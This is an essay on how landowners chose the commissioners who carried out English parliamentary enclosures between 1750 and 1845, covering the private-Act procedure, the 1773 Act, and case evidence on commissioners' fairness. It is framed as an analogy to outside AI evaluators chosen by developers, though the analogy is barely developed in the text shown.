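# Enclosure commissioners chosen by landowners, and what they predict for AI auditors chosen by developers

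## How a parish was enclosed and who chose the commissioners

Enclosure converted England's open fields and commons into separate private holdings and ended villagers' shared rights over the land. Landowners had enclosed by private agreement for centuries, but from about 1750 to 1830 they mostly went through Parliament, one locality at a time. A few landowners (the promoters) petitioned for a private Act. Parliament used the Act to name the commissioners, usually a handful of men, who would judge everyone's claims and divide the land. The promoters had generally picked these men before Parliament heard of the scheme.

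Like the landowners who chose enclosure commissioners, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) choose, and in some cases pay, the outside evaluators who report on their models. Enclosure is a useful comparison partly because it is over, and historians have argued about its results for more than a century. An estimate given to a parliamentary committee in 1844 put the number of private enclosure Acts at about 3,700. Turner (1986) estimates in *Parliamentary Enclosures* that Parliament enclosed 18 per cent of England's land in two bursts of about twenty years each, one in the 1760s and 1770s and the other during the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France.

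The powers to choose, pay and dismiss an inspector are separate, though one person may hold all three. In an enclosure, different people held them, and the power to dismiss a commissioner hardly existed.

### The village before enclosure

A farmer in an open-field village did not have a farm in the modern sense, a block of land with a hedge round it. The arable land lay in a few very large fields, and each field consisted of long narrow strips with different owners. One person's strips lay scattered across all the fields. The historians Hammond and Hammond (1911), in *The Village Labourer*, cite a reporter on Middlesex who in 1798 had known thirty landlords in a single field of 200 acres, each with land in ten or twenty places. (Their book is the most detailed source for much of what follows, and it is openly hostile to the landowners. Turner calls it polemical, but also says that later research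 has moved opinion back towards its view of the social damage.)

The villagers' animals grazed the stubble together after the harvest, so everyone in the village followed one cropping plan. The jury of the manor court, a local court under the lord of the manor, decided what to sow in each field and when to open it to livestock. In the hay meadows, the owners drew lots for pieces, carried away their hay and then let the animals in. The common, or waste, was rough pasture or woodland beyond the fields where the animals could graze all year.

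A common right was a right to use land owned by someone else, for example to graze a cow, cut turf or gather fuel. Some of these rights went with strips in the fields. Others went with a cottage, so a labourer who rented the cottage had the grazing too. Many villagers had no document and used the land as their parents had. The law gave this last group little protection, because the judges in Gateward's case had held in 1603 that the "inhabitants" of a place were too vague a body to own a right.

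Two people had claims over nearly everybody's land. The lord of the manor owned the soil of the waste, including its minerals and gravel, subject to the common rights. The tithe owner took, in principle, a tenth of the parish's produce every year. The tithe owner might be the parson, or a layman (an "impropriator") where the tithe had passed into private hands. Enclosure usually replaced the tithe with a grant of land. Addington, a critic of enclosure, complained in *An Enquiry into the Reasons for and against Inclosing the Open Fields* (1767) that landowners were giving up a sixth or a seventh of their fields to be rid of the tithe.

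Hammond and Hammond take Stanwell in Middlesex as a fair example of a village of the time. The commissioners' award, the legal document that set out the new division of land, listed four large proprietors, twenty-four moderate ones, twenty-four small ones and sixty-six cottagers with common rights.

Landowners wanted enclosure mainly because enclosed land rented for more. Addington, a critic of enclosure, admitted that rents on some estates rose from fifty or sixty pounds a year to a hundred. Some of that gain came from higher output. Turner finds that enclosed parishes in Northamptonshire around 1801 grew more grain per acre than open ones, though whether enclosure made farming more efficient in general is still disputed. Enclosure therefore probably increased a parish's total wealth, and the commissioners had a large say in who got it.

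### From a private meeting to a private Act

The process began with a private meeting of the largest landowners. Arthur Young, a well-known agricultural writer who was then an enthusiast for enclosure, wrote in 1771 that they generally agreed on the measure, settled the main points and chose their attorney before they called any general meeting. Addington's *Enquiry*, drawing on a writer who favoured enclosure, also reports that the solicitor and two or three principal proprietors settled the whole plan, and that the others learned of it when somebody asked for their signatures.

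The promoters chose the solicitor, and the choice mattered a good deal to the smaller owners, who had no say in it. The promoters' side approached these owners one at a time, and in many cases an owner first saw the bill when signing it. Others had already signed by then, so any change meant collecting their signatures again at extra expense. An owner who wanted a change could only trust the solicitor to make it later, in committee.

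The promoters then petitioned Parliament, and one signature could be enough. Lord Carbery petitioned to enclose Laxton, 1,200 acres, in 1772, and the House of Commons finished its part in nineteen days. At Haute Huntre, according to the opponents' own petition, the great majority were against the scheme and the promoters went ahead anyway. Promoters did not have to give the parish notice until the Commons made a standing order requiring it in 1774.

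Parliament gave leave for a bill almost automatically. The promoters had usually drafted it in advance and named the commissioners in it, so the commissioners had been chosen, at least on paper, before any outsider looked at the scheme.

The Commons then sent the bill to a committee, where people other than the promoters could still change the commissioners named in it. But the committee included the member in charge of the bill, other members he chose, and the members for the county and its neighbours. A Commons inquiry concluded in 1825 that the people on such committees were generally those with the most interest in the result.

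Parliament could change the promoters' choice of commissioners, but its response to an objection depended heavily on who was objecting. When Lord Strafford petitioned against the Wakefield bill, the committee let him appoint a commissioner. At Croydon, a group of freeholders, copyholders (tenants who held by the custom of the manor), leaseholders and householders complained that the promoters had named commissioners without consulting them, and asked to nominate a third. The Commons voted fifty-one to four against considering their petition.

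Opponents occasionally won. In 1767 a crowd of farmers from around Stanwell walked along Pall Mall with cockades in their hats because Parliament had rejected the bill to enclose their common. The promoters got it through on their second attempt. But the third reading, the House of Lords and the royal assent were formalities for most bills that survived the committee.

### The commissioners at work

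Berkshire Enclosure's *The processes of parliamentary enclosure*, an archive's guide to its records, describes what happened after the Act. The commissioners announced their appointment in the local newspapers and on the church door, and named a place, usually an inn, for their first meeting. There they and the surveyor swore to act "without prejudice or partiality". They then asked everyone who asserted an interest in the land to submit a claim, and displayed copies so that neighbours could dispute them.

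Claims had to be in writing. Under the Croydon Act, they also had to state the tenure of the property and give enough particulars to describe the claim "with Precision". A landowner's agent could do this in an afternoon, but a cottager who could not write, and who knew only that the family had always kept a cow on the common, would have found it much harder.

While the commissioners heard claims, the surveyor measured and mapped the parish. As the commissioners settled the new allotments, roads and drains, the surveyor marked them on the map and staked them out on the ground. The landowners had chosen the surveyor too. North Yorkshire Archives notes that some surveyors also acted as commissioners, and that some bills appointed only one commissioner. At the last meeting the commissioners signed and sealed the award. One copy went into the parish chest, and another usually went to Quarter Sessions,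 the county magistrates' court. The process took one to ten years, occasionally longer, from the landowners' first agreement to the award.

Within the terms of the Act, the commissioners could do almost as they liked. They decided by majority, and the writer Addington quotes saw no check on them except honour, conscience and the oath. Hammond and Hammond compare the rules on disputed claims in twelve enclosures. In five, the commissioners' decision was final, or nearly so (at Wakefield an objector could make them take a barrister's opinion, but they chose the barrister). In five others, a disappointed claimant could bring a lawsuit, a remedy for those who could afford it. At Knaresborough, the decision lay with arbitrators whom Parliament named in the Act, presumably on the promoters' nomination. Armley was the only one of the twelve where a neutral outsider chose who made the final decision.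 The Recorder of Leeds, a judge with no part in the enclosure, appointed the arbitrator there.

The landowners had to agree at the outset how to share the cost of enclosure, which included the fees of the solicitor, surveyor, commissioners and clerk as well as the charges for getting the Act. Turner gives an older estimate of £2 to £3 an acre and says that the true figure, with unavoidable fencing, could reach £12. Addington's *Enquiry* makes clear that the smaller owners contributed to all these costs, including the fees of the commissioners and surveyors. Enclosure therefore differed from the simplest case of a client who hires and pays an auditor, because small owners helped to pay commissioners whom large owners had picked. Some local peers, gentlemen and clergymen served as commissioners without a fee, but they knew the people who had chosen them.

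Once the Act had passed, nobody seems to have had the power to dismiss a commissioner. Hammond and Hammond describe the procedure stage by stage and mention no such power. The names could change while the bill was in committee, as they did at Otmoor, if someone powerful enough wanted better representation. After that the names were in a statute, and removing them would presumably have taken another statute. At Moreton Corbet, where one commissioner had charge of 1,950 acres, the Act even let the commissioner name a successor.

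This seemed a strong protection, since a landowner who disliked a ruling could not sack the commissioner who had made it. But commissioners often hoped for more work of the same kind. In 1808 a report of the Board of Agriculture, a body that promoted farming improvement, treated this as a reason for confidence, because a commissioner would want a reputation for integrity in order to get his next appointment. Hammond and Hammond answer that the next appointment would come from landowners, and that the poor would have been safer with commissioners who had no such prospects. Their argument is stronger, at least on incentives, because landowners could decline to hire a commissioner again.

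### The three seats

The best evidence on who chose the commissioners comes from Sir John Sinclair, a leading figure at the Board of Agriculture, who had 1,800 existing Acts examined while preparing a general enclosure bill in 1796. He found that there were usually three commissioners. The lord of the manor appointed one, the tithe owner another, and "the major part in value of the proprietors" the third. There were many exceptions. Some commissions had one member, and the Board's 1808 report refers to decisions by a majority of five.

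The proprietors filled the third seat by a vote weighted by the value of their land, so the largest of them could choose the commissioner without asking the rest. Tenants and cottagers without land had no vote.

Hammond and Hammond say that in every Act after 1774, Parliament fixed a definite share of the land for the lord of the manor and another for the tithe owner. Scarcely any Act guaranteed a share to the cottager or small proprietor, whose allotment depended on the commissioners' judgement. The lord and the tithe owner therefore had the least need to nominate a commissioner, yet each nominated one, while cottagers nominated none. Even so, Lord Thurlow, the Lord Chancellor, protested in 1781 that it was grossly unjust to leave a parson's property to commissioners of whom the parson had nominated only one.

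### How much consent the promoters needed

Value also decided whether an enclosure happened at all. Accounts of the threshold differ, most likely because Parliament never fixed one.

Berkshire Enclosure gives the lowest legal threshold for consent, a simple majority by value, though promoters tried to get nearly everyone's agreement to avoid expensive disputes later. A parliamentary committee reported in 1800 that there was no fixed rule, and that some cases had required three-fourths and others four-fifths. Parliament sometimes accepted less. Hammond and Hammond found that committees accepted just over three-fifths at Simpson and Louth. At Histon and Impington, in 1801, the owners of 1,020 acres out of 3,680 had not consented, which left about 72 per cent in favour. The Commons sent the bill back to the committee, which returned with figures in land tax instead, £188 out of £304, or about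 62 per cent, and the House accepted them.

Promoters had some leeway because a committee might count acres, annual value, land tax or the poor rate. At Bishopstone in Wiltshire in 1809, dissenting copyholders held 1,079 acres, but the committee reduced this to 474 by calculating the lord's and tithe owner's interests in the same land. Land already enclosed by hedges could also count, so a squire with a large private estate could outvote a village whose open fields he barely farmed.

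Prothero (1912), in *Open-Field Farms and Pasture Commons (1793-1815)*, a chapter of *English Farming Past and Present*, agrees that there was no fixed rule but says committees considered the number of people as well as the value of their property. Hammond and Hammond say that votes "were not counted but weighed", and Turner agrees with them. The cases above support their view. Whichever is right, the count covered only proprietors. It excluded cottagers whose common rights came with a rented cottage, and squatters and others who could not prove a legal right.

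Suppose a parish has 1,000 acres, all of equal value. Three owners hold 800 acres, and another thirty-seven hold the remaining 200, a little over five acres each on average. Thirty cottager households own no land but keep animals on the common.

The three large owners have 80 per cent of the value, enough to meet even the four-fifths test without another signature. They are 7.5 per cent of the forty owners and, counting each owner as one household, about 4 per cent of the seventy households in the parish. If one of the three is lord of the manor and another owns the tithes, each appoints a commissioner in that capacity, and the three together have enough land to choose the third. These three owners then choose every commissioner who will hear the claims of the other sixty-seven households.

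### What Parliament passed in 1773

Parliament passed the *Inclosure Act 1773* to help villagers farm open fields better while the fields stayed open. Its twenty-eight sections include no commissioners, survey, award or permanent division of the land, so people are mistaken when they credit this procedure to the Act, as they often do.

Under section 1, three-fourths of the occupiers, "in number and value", could agree on rules for cropping and fencing, with the consent of the owners and the tithe owner. The rules lapsed after six years or two rounds of the crop rotation. Each year the occupiers also elected field reeves to supervise the work (sections 3 to 6), and they shared the expenses in proportion to their land. Under section 15, the lord of the manor could lease out up to a twelfth of the waste for at most four years if three-fourths of those with common rights agreed. The net rent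 had to be spent on improving the rest of the waste.

Section 8 also preserved in full the common rights of cottagers who had no land in the fields, unless they agreed in writing to a payment or a limit. Section 9 let occupiers who wanted to stop grazing the fields in common set aside a separate common for the cottagers instead, but a majority of the cottagers who had not made such an agreement decided whether it was a fair equivalent. The ordinary private Act gave cottagers no comparable say.

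From section 20 on, the Act deals with replacing cattle with sheep on certain pastures, keeping rams off the commons in the autumn, who may sign for a minor or an owner overseas, and damages for breaking the agreed rules. Section 27 comes closest to enclosure in the usual sense, but it only preserves the freedom of people who already had the full right to enclose their own land. Prothero calls the Act "almost a dead letter" and names only one village that certainly applied it, Hunmanby in Yorkshire, and one that possibly did.

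Prothero, later Lord Ernle, also seems to be the source of the confusion, though he isn't to blame for it. His chapter opens with a correct description of the 1773 Act. About twenty-five pages later, it describes how landowners obtained a private Act, including the secret meeting at which they selected the solicitor and surveyor and nominated the commissioners. The 1773 Act's entry in a popular online encyclopedia cites this chapter but merges the two accounts, so that the petition, the commissioners and the landowners' abuses all appear to result from that Act. But the private-Act procedure is older. Prothero's source for it is Homer's *An essay on the nature and method of ascertaining the specifick shares*, published in 1766, and Addington was complaining about the same practices a year later.

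"The 1773 procedure" can properly mean the vote of occupiers and the yearly election of field reeves. When used for commissioners chosen by landowners, it can at most mean the practice under private Acts around 1773. That practice developed from parliamentary custom and the wording of hundreds of separate Acts, not from a single statute.

Small farmers had far more say under the 1773 Act than under a private enclosure Act. The occupiers chose their field reeves, bore the costs and held a new election every May, so they controlled selection, payment and, in effect, dismissal. Owners kept some control, since an occupier's consent to the first agreement was void without the owner's written authority. But agreement depended on the number of occupiers as well as their acreage. In the invented parish, if all forty owners farmed their own land, the three large ones would have needed the consent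 of twenty-seven of the thirty-seven small ones to change the crop rotation for six years, but they could abolish the open fields permanently by private Act without the consent of any.

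## How fairly the enclosure commissioners acted

Historians have argued for more than a century about whether the commissioners used their power fairly. One difficulty is that "unfair" can mean three things. A commissioner could cheat, for example by using his knowledge of valuations to buy land cheaply. He could favour the landowner who had appointed him when a decision might honestly go either way. Or he could apply the law evenly, even though it gave nothing to villagers who had used the common without a legal right to it. Proof that commissioners rarely cheated would not refute the other two complaints.

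### The case against the commissioners

Hammond and Hammond argue that enclosure sacrificed the poor and could have been carried out without doing so. Their case rests on the procedure, in which the promoters chose the commissioners and most villagers had no practical way to challenge them. The poor were therefore bound to suffer unless Parliament protected them, which it seldom did. The argument does not depend on commissioners taking bribes or falsifying awards, and the chapters on procedure contain few examples of either.

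Critics objected that the book ignored the extra food that enclosure produced, and that a system open to abuse may still have worked fairly in most cases. The couple answered in a 1913 preface that feeding Manchester and Leeds had not made life cheaper for the farm labourer. They added that the labourer's greater poverty looked worse the more enclosure had enriched the country. They also denied relying on a few bad cases, saying that their evidence was the ordinary procedure for enclosure.

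Arthur Young is the critics' most useful witness because he had campaigned for enclosure. Even in 1771 he complained that commissioners held "a despotic power known in no other branch of business in this free country". By 1801 he had noticed that cottagers who had kept a little land were remarkably determined to stay off poor relief. He reviewed the Acts and concluded that nineteen out of twenty injured the poor. A Mr Forster of Norwich, who had served as commissioner in twenty enclosures, told him he regretted helping to injure 2,000 poor people, about twenty families in each parish. In an essay, Young imagined a villager saying, "I had a cow and an Act of Parliament has taken it from me." The Board of Agriculture, which employed Young as its secretary, let him print the essay only as an unofficial document.

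Otmoor in Oxfordshire, one of the cases Hammond and Hammond describe at length, was a wet common of about 4,000 acres shared by seven villages. Residents grazed as many animals as they liked, whether or not they had land. Geese did well on the coarse grass, and an Oxford newspaper estimated that a cottager sometimes made £20 a year from them.

The Duke of Marlborough and others petitioned to drain and divide the moor in 1801. Crowds in three villages stopped the promoters' man from fixing the required notices to the church doors, so he read the notices aloud and threw them into the churchyards. The bill failed only after two landowners complained that it neglected their interests. When the promoters tried again in 1814, armed crowds kept the notices off two church doors for three Sundays in a row. The Duke and the Earl of Abingdon both objected to parts of the new bill, and the Commons committee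 amended it to satisfy them and changed the commissioners. A petition from freeholders and cottagers in four parishes arrived too late. The Commons ordered it to lie on the table and passed the bill the same day.

The Act gave Lord Abingdon a sixteenth of the moor for his rights in the soil and an eighth for the tithes, about 750 acres in all. The rest went to the villages as separate pastures, which the owners of the greater part by value could choose to divide at any time. In that division the owner of each house received a small share, so a tenant who had kept geese for years got nothing. Cottagers who did own their houses had to pay part of the cost of draining and dividing the moor before taking possession, and then had to fence their plots, which most could not afford. In the spring of 1819 speculators bought cottagers' shares for £5 each and persuaded the commissioners to combine them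 into one valuable estate.

Enclosing Otmoor cost between £20,000 and £30,000, more than the land was worth, and much of the soil proved nearly useless. The commissioner had also cut a new channel for the river Ray, which flooded good farmland above the moor. In 1829 the farmers there broke the banks. The judge at their trial held that the commissioner had exceeded his powers and directed the jury to acquit them. The villagers wrongly took this to mean that the enclosure itself was void. On 6 September 1830 about a thousand men, women and children walked the moor's seven-mile boundary and pulled down every fence on the way. Cavalry sent forty-four of them to Oxford in wagons, but a crowd at St Giles' Fair freed them all. Magistrates were still asking for soldiers in 1832.

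The commissioners at Otmoor mishandled a river and did favors for some speculators. But the villagers lost the moor mainly because of the terms of the Act, which even scrupulous commissioners would have had to carry out.

### Honest and dishonest commissioners

In the 1940s historians began searching the archives for evidence of how commissioners had behaved. *Parliamentary enclosure in eastern Yorkshire, 1725-1860* (Crowther, 1983) reports that W. E. Tate studied the midland counties and found the commissioners to be, in general, men of integrity. *Some Social and Economic Considerations of Parliamentary Enclosure in Buckinghamshire. 1738-1865* (Turner, 1973) places Tate between the two camps and says that a shortage of sources kept him from proving the point. Tate wrote in 1951 that reliable contemporary evidence seemed very difficult to obtain. M. W. Beresford, writing in 1946, found at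 least one greedy commissioner, who spent 68 days on a Warwickshire enclosure but was paid three guineas a day for 183 days because he charged a full day for each journey to and from a meeting.

By the time Turner wrote, solicitors and estates had deposited many more papers in the county record offices, including commissioners' minute books. Turner identified 143 people who served in Buckinghamshire. A few come across as scrupulously honest and others as very doubtful, but most remain what Turner calls "an unidentified group of assorted evils and virtues". The minute books generally reflect well on the commissioners, showing that they heard objections and often changed their decisions.

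Some of the other evidence that the commissioners acted fairly is weaker than it looks. Turner notes that two Buckinghamshire awards record the commissioners' "particular regard" for the convenience of the smallest proprietors. But the awards may only repeat a legal formula, because the general Act of 1801 had already required this regard in almost the same words.

Crowther's study of 273 townships in eastern Yorkshire provides better evidence, because Crowther could sometimes compare what small owners asked for with what they got. At South Cave, enclosed between 1785 and 1787, John Hodgson asked the commissioners in a misspelt note to put his allotment next to his croft, a small plot by the house, and they did. Samuel Dunn made the same request for three common rights and got three acres beside his croft. William Elmhirst, a Lincolnshire commissioner, told Young that he always set out the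 smallest allotments first, because their owners could not defend themselves. Crowther also found that Quakers, who had a reputation for honest dealing, served as commissioners in at least a third of the region's enclosures.

These requests were easy to grant because small allotments made up little of the total acreage and fitted naturally near the village, where the small closes already lay. The large owners were usually content with land further out, where they planned to build new farmhouses.

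The same thesis contains a clear case of corruption. In 1801 Parliament barred the agents of interested landowners from serving as commissioners, but John Hall, Lord Hotham's land agent, served at Etton, South Dalton and Cherry Burton around 1820. At Etton, Hotham received 916 acres, of which Hall and others had bought 632 for him between the Act and the award. At South Dalton, Hall bought land for Hotham while he was valuing and dividing it. Unlike the small owners, Hall knew how much land their common rights would bring them. A farmer named John Sherwood asked £630 for a house and common right. Hall got them for £550, and told Hotham that Sherwood would have wanted more had he known what they were worth. Sherwood was in no position to haggle because he hoped for a good farm from Hotham after the enclosure. Hall congratulated Hotham on being "Cock of the Field". Hotham ended up with about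 1,500 acres, 94 per cent of the land in the award.

Crowther declines to condemn all commissioners on the evidence of one man's letters. That is fair, but historians know what Hall did only because the letters survived. An award lists who received land and where. It would not normally show that the seller did not know the land's value, or that the buyer's agent had just valued it. Clean minute books and awards are therefore weak evidence that this kind of cheating did not happen.

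Some commissioners also bought land for themselves. Crowther found several who bought in a parish they were enclosing before the award was complete, although Hammond and Hammond believed that commissioners could not do this even before 1801. Robert Dunn bought 39 acres at Roos and then allotted them to himself. Another commissioner in the same enclosure received 65 acres that he had bought after the allotments were staked out.

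It is harder to judge whether commissioners padded their fees. At Fridaythorpe, enclosed between 1810 and 1817, the Act allowed commissioners two guineas a day. One received £189 and the other, John Singleton, £760 17s, or roughly 360 days' pay. Singleton may have done far more of the work, but his total is hard to explain because only twenty-one owners were involved and he lived within five miles. Slow and expensive work also cost the large owners money, so it is not evidence that a commissioner favoured them.

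### Leaning towards the people who appointed them

Commissioners swore to be impartial, but some seem to have acted mainly for whoever had appointed them. Turner tabulated attendance at twenty Buckinghamshire enclosures. At Stewkley, John Davis came on 26 of 216 days, and only when the business concerned the Bishop of Oxford's tithe allotment. The evidence is weaker for John Trumper, who represented Eton College at Bledlow. He came on 90 of 127 days, apparently when the College's interests were under discussion, though he may also have been ill.

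In eastern Yorkshire, ten commissioners also worked as land agents. This did not always matter, as when John Outram enclosed two estates for his employer, Sir Griffith Boynton, who was the only person besides the tithe owner to receive land there. But John Levitt was steward to L. B. Barnard, a large owner at both South Cave and Walkington, and was a commissioner in both places. Barnard bought several large properties at South Cave during the enclosure, when Levitt was well placed to advise on bargains. In the same enclosure, Hodgson and Dunn got their plots beside their crofts. A commissioner could evidently be considerate to cottagers about where their land lay and still help his employer on larger matters.

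At Walkington another substantial owner, Marmaduke Constable, complained to Barnard that Levitt and the Bishop of Durham's commissioner stood "not in a neutral but biased Situation". He also wrote that he had heard the award was the work of a majority of the five commissioners.

Commissioners had reason to please the landowners who chose them. Turner lists 143 commissioners in Buckinghamshire, who held 364 appointments between them. Eighty-three served there only once. The other sixty held 281 of the appointments, or 77 per cent, and the busiest, John Fellows, served twenty-nine times. So most decisions probably came from people whom landowners had hired before and might hire again. Some of this repeat hiring is innocent, since anyone choosing a commissioner would want one with experience.

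If the lord's commissioner sided with the lord, the appointment may have swayed him, or the lord may have picked someone who already agreed with him. It is hard to tell from the records which happened. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated the two effects for modern arbitrators, private judges whom the parties to a dispute often appoint one each. They gave arbitration professionals hypothetical cases and randomly varied which party had supposedly appointed them. The professionals tended to favour the party they believed had appointed them. Because the appointer was assigned at random, their earlier sympathies cannot explain the result. Their answers also had no effect on any real fee or future work, whereas an enclosure commissioner had both to consider.

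If commissioners lean towards whoever appointed them, a board with one nominee each for the lord, the tithe owner and the other large proprietors might still treat those three interests fairly, because the other two commissioners would resist anyone who leaned too far, but no commissioner would lean towards the cottagers. This suggests that dividing the seats protects only the groups that choose a commissioner, which a few cases can test.

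Monks Risborough, enclosed between 1830 and 1839, was unusual because the poor had their own commissioner, Sir John Dashwood King. According to Turner, he was "a considerable thorn" to the other commissioners until they agreed on a compromise about where the poor's allotment should lie. This is what we would expect if commissioners favoured the interests they were appointed to represent. But it is only one case, and King's rank made him hard for the others to ignore.

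Owners could also have a commissioner of their own choosing and still have little influence. At South Dalton, two owners who distrusted the scheme asked for a farmer named Musgrave as commissioner. Hall remarked that Musgrave had never done such work and would be like "a child in arms". Musgrave seems to have been appointed, and Hall later assured Hotham that he had kept his colleague ignorant of the calculations. At Princes Risborough in the early 1820s, Charles Smith, who sat for the majority of the landowners, was experienced enough to object in detail. He wanted the owners to see their allotments again before anyone staked them out, and he opposed surfacing a private road at public expense, but the other two commissioners repeatedly outvoted him.

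Owners with no commissioner of their own sometimes did well, as at South Cave or wherever Elmhirst was in charge, so the idea needs some qualification. They depended on the consciences of commissioners chosen by others, and that seems to have worked best when the large owners lost nothing by it.

### Burton Latimer and the people without a legal claim

Burton Latimer, a Northamptonshire parish of about 2,500 acres, had a common of nearly 800 acres called the wold. The local-history site burtonlatimer.info adapts its account of the enclosure of 1803 from *Commoners* (1993), J. M. Neeson's book on common rights. Any householder could graze a cow on the wold for free, cut furze there for fuel, and put the cow on the stubble after the harvest for a few shillings. Householders had these rights because they lived in the parish, whether or not they owned land or rented a particular cottage.

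The commissioners heard good evidence of this. Henry Eady, who was about eighty and had lived there for sixty years, told them that "every House Dweller" who kept a cow could use the stubble for four shillings. Thomas Daniels said the same. The churchwardens and overseers claimed on behalf of the poor inhabitants, and the tithe owner supported them. But the courts had held since Gateward's case that the inhabitants of a place could not own a common right as a body, so this kind of custom gave individual householders very little legal support.

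Sir William Dolben, a member of Parliament and lord of the neighbouring manor, asked for the bill to be changed to provide better compensation for the poor and free fencing of the land that charities held for them. The promoters had already discussed his amendments with the committee's friendly chairman, and the committee rejected them all. The promoters' agent reported that the chairman thought the clause on the poor could not be "put better than it is".

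The commissioners set aside about seventy-three acres of unimproved land to replace the wold, roughly 9 per cent of the wold's area. The rector and churchwardens were to spend the rent from it on poor relief as they saw fit. Households that had been able to feed their own cows received none of this land, but could apply for help.

Nothing in this account suggests that the commissioners lied, took bribes or ignored a valid legal claim. Landlords owned most of the cottages with common rights, and only four cottages had owners living in them, so even commissioners who strictly followed legal title would have given landlords most of the compensation for those rights. Forster of Norwich had presumably seen something similar. He regretted harming 2,000 people but did not say he had broken any rules in doing so.

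Strictness about paperwork could have the same effect. In 1774 several people with interests in Knaresborough Forest told Parliament that the commissioners had disallowed their claims because of mistakes in describing the property, although the mistakes did not affect the merits of the claims. At King's Sedgmoor in Somerset, only 1,798 of 4,063 claims succeeded. Some of the rest were no doubt inflated or false, and the totals alone do not show how many were good claims that were badly presented.

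### What a lack of objections proves

Few people took the commissioners to court. Crowther searched the Quarter Sessions files for eastern Yorkshire and found no appeal by any proprietor. Turner describes appeals from only seven enclosures in Buckinghamshire, and a parliamentary committee of 1844 heard only minor criticism of commissioners. Neither historian treats the scarcity of appeals as proof of fairness, because an appeal was expensive and the magistrates who heard it were local gentry.

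The number of appeals against enclosure commissioners is almost no guide to how many people they wronged unless we know roughly what share of victims would have appealed. A county's court files would contain two cases if the commissioners had wronged two hundred small owners and one in a hundred dared to appeal, but also if they had wronged only four people and half of them had appealed.

The people who did appeal in Buckinghamshire included a marquis and two earls, the member of Parliament Scrope Bernard, Sir John Dashwood King, and the officers and inhabitants of whole parishes. Several lost, and the court charged King £65 17s in costs. The most persistent was John Tupp of Horton, who complained in 1800 about the size and position of his allotment and about a brook that the commissioners had diverted over his land. He lost on the allotment but won on the brook, and had to return to court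 in 1802 and again in 1805 because the commissioners had not done what the court ordered. They eventually owed him £187 in costs. Tupp's case shows that an appeal could work for someone able to pursue it for five years.

The vicar of Ulceby in Lincolnshire believed that John Burcham, a commissioner who was also steward to the largest landowner, had treated him unjustly. He complained to his bishop, who replied that a commissioner's power was too absolute to resist successfully. The vicar thought an appeal to Quarter Sessions would be hopeless against such influential opponents, so he did not make one.

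Signing a petition cost less than going to court, and far more people did it. At Burton Latimer, seventy-eight people, representing almost half the parish, signed against the enclosure bill. But the Journal of the House of Commons recorded only how much land the opponents owned. According to burtonlatimer.info, Parliament therefore did not notice the opposition of fifty-seven commoners with little or no land and eight tenants who owned none worth taxing. A historian who relied on the Journal would also miss these sixty-five people, who made up five-sixths of the signers.

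Those people were objecting to the enclosure, not to the commissioners, who had not started work. In some places, people may have had little to object to. Crowther found that many eastern Yorkshire townships with numerous owners enclosed early and with almost general consent.

### What happened to the land and the people

Burton Latimer had twenty-two owner-occupiers before the enclosure. Five years later, seven of them no longer owned or rented any land, six owned less than before, and nine had kept or increased their holdings. Almost half of the small tenants had also stopped renting. These are heavy losses for five years, but without figures for a similar parish that stayed open, it is hard to say how many of these people would have given up land anyway. In eastern Yorkshire, by contrast, Crowther found from land sales in thirty-four townships that most owners kept their land throughout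 the enclosure, though many mortgaged it, probably to meet the costs. South Dalton, where almost everyone sold to Hotham, was an exception.

The argument over villagers who owned no land is mainly about how many of them had used the commons. *From Unanimity to Proportionality* (2013), a legal history of the consent rules, contrasts Neeson's *Commoners*, which finds significant effects on the peasantry, with a 2001 article by Leigh Shaw-Taylor, which finds limited effects. Shaw-Taylor argues that enclosure did not turn farm labourers into a class dependent on wages, because few had common rights by this time and most already relied on wages.

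The evidence from Burton Latimer partly supports both Neeson and Shaw-Taylor. Every householder there had the right to graze a cow, which fits Neeson's case that common rights were broad. But the right was no use to a family that couldn't afford a cow, and the account doesn't record how many families kept one. Of the twenty-three landless petitioners whose occupations are known, only six were labourers, while nine were weavers or craftsmen. So the loss of a common could hurt many poor villagers even if Shaw-Taylor is right about labourers.

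The widest statistical study is *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024). It compares 1,163 parishes that enclosed by Act with about 2,500 that did not, as they stood around 1830. Owners applied for an Act where they expected to gain from it, so a plain comparison would mislead. The study therefore uses an instrumental variable, something that alters a parish's chance of enclosing but should not otherwise affect its farming. The instrument is the share of petitions that succeeded among nearby parishes with similar representation in Parliament. The same local members tended to sit on the committees for all these parishes, so a parish in a group with a high success rate was more likely to get its bill through.

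By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent and the Gini coefficient for land by 22 percentage points. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything, and it averaged 0.74 in the sample. Both estimates apply to parishes whose enclosure depended on how readily the committees passed bills. Heldring and colleagues put the gain in yields for the average parish 75 to 78 per cent lower, which works out at about 10 or 11 per cent. They also compared rents on charity-owned plots before and after enclosure and found a rise of about 25 per cent of the average rent.

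The inequality estimate is probably too large to describe a typical enclosure, because adding it to the sample average would give a parish a coefficient of 0.96, close to having a single owner. If its direction is right, the estimate supports the Hammond and Hammond view that large owners took most of the gain, while the yields support their critics on food. The estimate does not show whether commissioners were to blame, because either a dishonest valuation or an honest bill for fencing could force a small owner to sell. It also measures only the value of plots of land, so it leaves out the householders of Burton Latimer who had kept cows on the wold but owned no land before or after enclosure.

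## How Parliament changed the appointment of commissioners, 1774 to 1845

For about sixty years Parliament answered complaints about enclosure with rules on notice, accounts and conflicts of interest, and left the choice of commissioners to the landowners. An Act of 1836 gave small owners more weight in that choice. In 1845 Parliament set up a central body of government commissioners, but that body mostly supervised, and the owners in a parish still usually picked the person who divided their land.

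### Notice, accounts and the lord's bailiff

The House of Commons made the first rules in 1774 as standing orders, which govern its own business and don't require an Act. One order required promoters to fix a notice of their petition to the door of every parish church affected, on three Sundays in August or September. Hammond and Hammond explain the order by citing a Commons committee of 1775, which said that owners had often known nothing about the enclosure of their own land until it was virtually finished.

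The order addressed only secrecy. A villager who read the notice was usually too late to influence the choice of solicitor or commissioners. The rule also did not cover the whole country, since a member was still asking the House to extend it to the remaining counties in December 1800.

Opponents who heard of a bill in time still had to get past the committee. In November 1775 promoters petitioned to enclose King's Sedgmoor in Somerset, about 18,000 acres. Opponents gathered 749 signatures and supporters 213, but the committee's chairman, George Selwyn, reported in favour anyway. His private letters, which Hammond and Hammond print, show that he did so to help a friend, Lord Bolingbroke, who hoped to clear £30,000 from the enclosure and pay off his debts. The House defeated the bill by 59 votes to 35, but only because the promoters had collected consents to one text and submitted another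 that differed in twenty places. Selwyn thought a better turnout of friends would have saved the bill.

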